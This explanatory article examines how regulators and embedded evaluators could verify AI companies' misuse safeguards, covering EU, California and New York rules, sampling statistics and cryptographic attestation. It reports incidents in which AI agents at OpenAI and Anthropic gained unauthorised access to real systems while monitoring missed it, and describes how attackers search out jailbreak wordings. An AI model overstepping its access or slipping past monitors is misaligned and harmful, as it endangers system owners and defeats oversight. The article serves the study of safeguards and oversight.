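OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged incidents in which models ran with safeguards off. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Gioino, and its monitoring missed what the agents were doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration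 had connected them. They ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests.

Finding these incidents afterwards was difficult even for the company that held the records. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search for transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search turned up about 141,000, and Anthropic found three of the incidents among them. The search missed another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed that set only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

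In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (quoted earlier as thezvi) uses this episode to challenge one of Anthropic's main arguments, that its automated monitoring would probably catch a seriously misbehaving model. Mowshowitz says Anthropic didn't notice models breaking into real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Chan also doubts AI reviewers, and called the tools that investigators used on the OpenAI agents' records "super, super unreliable". The same doubt applies to Claude's scan of the contractor transcripts. Staff read only a fraction of what Claude had flagged, and the published account doesn't mention them reading anything it had passed as harmless.

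Anthropic has since narrowed the difference between internal and public use. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after-the-fact monitoring now covers most internal use of its most advanced models as agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would address the kind of mistake behind the contractor gap, in which a setting for one group of users applied to another.

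### What assessors inside the companies can see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model through an API and published on the company's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot that went further in one respect, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models.

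METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much an evaluator can learn from documents alone. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would think.

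A review of this kind still depends on what the company thought to write down. Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms, so a reviewer using only the February report would have had no reason to ask about them.

Access inside the company could help outsiders tell whether a safeguard is switched on and working. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The researchers can ask an engineer which systems a classifier doesn't cover, which they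 couldn't learn by testing through the API.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

The first results under high access came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know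 that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

As an independent reviewer, METR disagreed in part with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

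OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

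Critics say this is less than OpenAI promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

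Apollo and Transluce will study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's tests would reveal it if they didn't. Neither pilot's agreed scope includes checking whether a misuse safeguard, such as a biology filter, runs on every route to a model. METR's broader access at Anthropic would let it ask about this, but its published work so far concerns misalignment and automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. The contractor gap was a simpler failure. An assessor with a list of the routes to the model and the request counts for each could have found it without any new science.

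## Could a regulator verify these safeguards?

The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. A regulator can have a legal right to similar access, as the European Commission has had since August 2026. With that access, a regulator could check most of what a provider says about its safeguards. The most important claim, that a safeguard stops people determined to get past it, is also the hardest to check.

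### Four claims in one

When a provider says "we block requests for help with biological weapons", it is claiming that the safeguard exists, is the version that testers examined, runs on all the traffic it should, and works. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Anthropic's biology classifiers existed and had held up well in red-teaming while its contractor platforms ran without them. And when Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers in June, earlier tests of that classifier no longer covered the one in use.

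A regulator can draw on four kinds of evidence: documents, test accounts, logs and white-box access. Documents record what a provider has promised, so a regulator can use them to penalise false statements but not to confirm that a statement is true. Test accounts show what an ordinary user experiences, and logs record what happened to other users' requests. White-box access lets an inspector examine the safeguards' components and rerun them. The table gives the least intrusive evidence that could reasonably settle each claim.

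| Control | It exists | It is the tested version | It runs on all relevant traffic | It works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter or output classifier | Test accounts | White-box access to the classifier file | Logs and an independent count of requests | Test accounts, including red-teaming |
| Probe | White-box access | White-box access to the probe and the model | Logs and an independent count | Test accounts for the whole system, white-box access for the probe alone |
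| Steering | White-box access | White-box access to the vector, layer and strength | Logs, if the provider records each edit | White-box comparison with steering on and off |
| Weight-level change | White-box access to both versions | White-box access to the model file | Records of which file each server loaded | Test accounts for behaviour, white-box fine-tuning to see whether knowledge returns |

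An inspector can confirm that some filter exists by sending a prompt that should be blocked. This test can't show whether the filter is a probe or a text classifier, because both lead to the same refusal. The difference rarely matters, but it would if a law required one or the other.

The third claim always depends on records that the provider holds, so an inspector needs an independent count of requests to compare with the log. Billing records would provide that count for paying customers, but staff and contractors aren't billed, so for them the inspector would need request counts from every server that runs the model.

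### What 3,000 blocked prompts would prove

Suppose an inspector sends 3,000 harmful prompts, drawn at random from a large collection, and the safeguard blocks every one. If its true miss rate on that collection is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

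If a safeguard catches all 3,000 prompts in a test, the inspector can be fairly confident that it misses no more than about one in a thousand such prompts. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials when there are no misses. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 prompts without a miss.

The bound applies only to the collection the prompts came from. If they were all plain requests in English, the inspector learns little about requests in Turkish or requests hidden in computer code. Dividing the 3,000 prompts equally among ten kinds leaves 300 of each, which gives a bound of 1% per kind. The prompts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 are rewordings of 50 questions, and the safeguard treats all rewordings of a question alike, the inspector has only 50 independent trials and a bound of about 6%.

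Testing a safeguard on random prompts can understate the risk from an attacker, who searches for prompts that work. If one wording in 10,000 gets through, a test of 3,000 random prompts would find no failures 74% of the time, so the safeguard would probably pass. An attacker whose software tries 30,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. The miss rate for that attacker's next request may be close to 100%, although the average over all wordings is still 0.01%. Testing more random prompts doesn't fix this, because the attacker's prompts come from a different distribution, which depends on the safeguard itself.

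Random testing is still a good way to catch broken or missing safeguards, a failure that went unnoticed for eleven months at Anthropic. The inspector should also include harmless prompts to measure false alarms. The test accounts need to look ordinary, because a provider could in principle give known inspectors stricter filtering than everyone else. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

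### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk", which are meant to be the most capable ones. Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). They must also mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The article doesn't require a filter or any other particular control. It doesn't require outside testers either, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

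The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Act, providers who don't follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*). The Code's safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The list doesn't include probes or steering. Probes would probably count as monitoring, and steering as a way of changing the model's behaviour, but a signatory could use neither and still comply.

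A signatory must describe its safeguards in a Model Report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report covers every safety mitigation, how it meets the robustness standard and its limitations, and explains how mitigations differ between versions of the model. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories keep a more detailed description of the safeguards for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request.

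These duties bear mostly on the first claim and partly on the second. The chapter's definition of "model" helps somewhat with the third, because it includes the most advanced versions that run with limited or no safeguards. A signatory therefore can't confine its risk assessment to the filtered public product. But the reporting list doesn't include the share of requests that each safeguard checked, which would have exposed the contractor gap.

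The chapter goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories must tell the AI Office what access their independent external evaluators received, or justify not using any. The chapter also sets a limit, normally 30 business days, on how long a signatory can delay the findings of outside researchers who follow its disclosure procedure.

Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day deadline. The signatory must eventually report the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. A bypass that causes no harm doesn't trigger these deadlines. The chapter treats a narrow escape as a "near miss", which can require the signatory to update its Model Report.

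In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment moved the duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published before the final text, also said the delay would not affect the AI Office's powers over these models.

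CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider makes both the model and the system. Filters usually sit in the system around the model, so splitting oversight of the model and the system between authorities would have made it harder to check how they work together.

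### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of their wording. Both cover "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and both put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

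California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to mitigations and its use of third parties to assess whether they are effective. The developer chooses the mitigations. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety.

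The obligation to follow the framework may be stronger than it looks. If a developer's framework promises a biology classifier on every public route and the developer leaves a route uncovered, it may have broken the law even though the law never mentions classifiers. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. These rules give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make few specific ones, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

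The states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and injury or death caused by stolen or altered weights or by a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the only entry that doesn't require physical harm or major damage. It doesn't cover a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm, or a filter that someone has accidentally switched off.

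The definition of "deploy" leaves a similar gap because it excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which probably describes the contractor platforms. Large developers must still send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the states, every three months by default, but these summaries can include only the risks the developer has thought to assess.

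| | EU AI Act and its Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Particular safeguard required | No, though the Code lists examples | No | No |
| Description of safeguards | Detailed report to the AI Office under the Code | Published framework and summaries, with redactions allowed | Much the same, with the framework "in detail" |
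| Outside testing | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties |
| First incident report | Usually 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Civil penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

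The New York penalty amounts come from the bill text of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They are small for companies of this size, but they apply to developers that fail to follow their own frameworks as well as to those that fail to report.

### Powers of inspection

Neither state law sets out a procedure for inspecting weights or servers. California's attorney general can sue, and whistleblower protections may help expose a hidden failure. New York may eventually go further, because the amended act gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will pay for the office that does this work.

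The EU's powers are much stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Rules on how it inspects models followed on 10 August, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They allow it to request API access to a model, as well as access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations appear to be part of that state, so an inspector could read the same activations as a probe, or switch off a steering vector and compare the answers. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access.

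On paper, this is enough to test all four claims, including coverage, which neither test accounts nor a Model Report could settle.

The Commission can also make a provider turn off logging of its inspectors' activity. This helps keep the provider from recognising a test and preparing for it, but it could also disable the safeguards. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single flag had switched off both logging and blocking. If an inspector's private session works the same way, the inspector will be testing an unguarded model that no customer uses. Inspectors should therefore confirm the safeguards with ordinary accounts first.

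Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, but these powers don't amount to routine inspection. It must first consult a board of member states. It may also open a "structured dialogue" about internal safeguards before it asks for access, which would be the natural time to ask which routes a classifier doesn't cover.

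The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it considers their contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and others with the most experience inside these companies could have difficulty meeting that test, depending on their agreements. According to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, the AI Office's own projected staff and budget are also inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

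### Technical ways to prove what ran

Cryptography and secure hardware could let a regulator check some claims without relying on the provider's word, and in some cases without seeing the model's weights. These methods show which software ran and what it did, but not whether a safeguard works.

The simplest is a cryptographic commitment. The provider computes a hash of a file $w$, such as a classifier or a model's weights, together with a random number $r$:

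$$c = H(r \,\|\, w)$$

The provider gives the hash $c$ to the regulator before testing begins. Later, it can reveal the random number $r$ and the weights $w$ to an inspector, who recomputes the hash. Changing even one weight would give a different result, and no one knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash. The random number keeps anyone from guessing a short file, such as a word list, by hashing likely candidates. Commitments take little computation, and software companies have used hashes to identify files for decades. But a provider could commit to one classifier and run another.

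Attestation by secure hardware lets an inspector check which software a server has loaded. When the server starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The inspector supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign as well, so the provider can't replay an old answer. Nvidia has sold graphics processors with this feature since its H100 generation. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language model queries on an H100 in its protected mode.

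Apple uses attestation at scale in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too large for a phone. Apple publishes the hashes of its server software in a public log, and a user's device won't send data to a server whose software isn't listed. This restriction matters because attestation alone proves only that a particular server runs the right software, and a provider could send some of its traffic to another server.

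Someone with physical access to the machine can attack it. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could be used to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors and forge proofs with them. Chip makers mostly design these systems to protect a customer's data from remote intruders. Here the possible attacker is the provider, which owns the servers, so a regulator would also need seals, cameras or unannounced visits.

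A tamper-evident log records each decision so that nobody can alter the record later without detection. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. The provider sends that hash to the regulator every hour or day. For a log of 10 million exchanges, proving that it contains a given entry takes 24 hashes, less than a kilobyte. The design is mature, and browsers have relied for years on public logs of website certificates that use it. A regulator can't use the log to detect exchanges that never entered it. Giving users a receipt for each exchange would help, because they could check that their own exchanges were included.

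The most ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short mathematical proof that the provider ran a computation correctly, using the weights it committed to, without revealing those weights. A regulator could then verify that a secret classifier gave a certain score to a certain text.

The difficulty is that proving a model's computation takes much longer than running it. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, whereas the pass itself takes about a second or less. Newer systems may well be faster. At 15 minutes each, proving the classifier's work on 10 million exchanges a day would require about 104,000 processors running around the clock. Proving a random 1 in 10,000 of those exchanges would require about ten.

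A small sample can be enough to catch a provider that skips the classifier. If the provider skips it on 1% of exchanges, 300 randomly chosen log entries have about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped exchange, by the rule of three. The regulator has to choose the entries after the provider has committed to the log. Otherwise, the provider could run the classifier only on the exchanges for which it expects to need proof.

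| | Commitment | Attestation | Tamper-evident log | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or classifier | The file is the one testers examined | This server loaded it | Nobody changed the recorded score | The committed classifier gave this text this score |
| Probe | The probe and its model are unchanged | This server loaded both | Nobody changed the recorded score | The score came from the model's real activations |
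| Steering vector | The vector, layer and strength are unchanged | This server loaded the software that applies them | Which requests it altered, if the software records them | The answer came from the steered computation |
| Edited model | The weights are unchanged | This server loaded them | Which version answered | The answer came from these weights |

Probes lose their computational advantage under the last method. Proving a probe's own arithmetic would be easy because it is so small, but the proof would mean little unless it also covered where the activations came from. The provider would have to prove the guarded model's computation up to the last layer the probe reads. For a large model, that takes far more computation than proving a small text classifier's computation.

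An inspector with access to the weights can instead run the sampled exchanges again and compare the scores, which takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The scores may differ in their last digits because processors add numbers in different orders when they handle different batches, so the inspector has to allow a small tolerance. Since the EU can demand weights, zero-knowledge proofs would add little there. They would be more useful where a regulator has no such right, or where governments want to check one another's companies.

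### Official guidance on evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* in 2025, with a template for developers to fill in. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies why all this is enough. The first step is the most useful for a regulator, because a claim that safeguards work can't be tested until someone specifies which attackers they must stop and how much effort those attackers can put in.

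In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. It recommends practices for measuring and managing misuse, from planning to monitoring after release, and lists documents a developer could keep as evidence. Both publications are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark such as a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of red-teaming hours. Both also give much less attention to coverage than to robustness, so an inspector who followed them closely could still overlook a route that no safeguard covers.

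### Should the law regulate outcomes or methods?

The usual argument for regulating outcomes is that methods change too fast for legislation. A law written in early 2025 might have required separate classifiers for prompts and answers, a design that Anthropic replaced within a year. The EU's Code allows for such changes by recognising providers that achieve equal or better safety through other means.

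The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 show how hard outcomes are to judge. Anthropic reports that the controls stemmed from a bypass by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. An administration official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), so lost trust seems to have played a part.

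Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that no provider can make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these findings are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no new capability.

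The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). By then, the department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the department restricted the model. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong".

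An outcome rule needs a threshold somewhere between "no jailbreaks" and "no catastrophes". Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on added capability. The companies that would have to meet the standard are also writing it, so a regulator would need to set the thresholds itself. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to both models and safeguards for testing, and says it favours binding rules for the whole industry.

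The objection to regulating outcomes is that a regulator can't wait to observe the outcome people care about most, a mass-casualty attack. It has to rely on substitutes such as red-teaming results, which soon go out of date. Some rules about method are much easier to check. An inspector can confirm that every route to a model has a classifier, or that a provider keeps a log for 30 days, without determining how robust the safeguards are.

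The stronger case is for requiring records and letting the provider choose its techniques, such as probes, filters or steering. A law could require a provider to commit to each version of its safeguards, list every route to the model and report how many requests on each route went unchecked. The provider would still have to show that its safeguards work, and regulators could make that test harder as attackers improve. Such a rule would also make hidden steering harder to defend, because a provider that altered some users' answers would have to record which ones.
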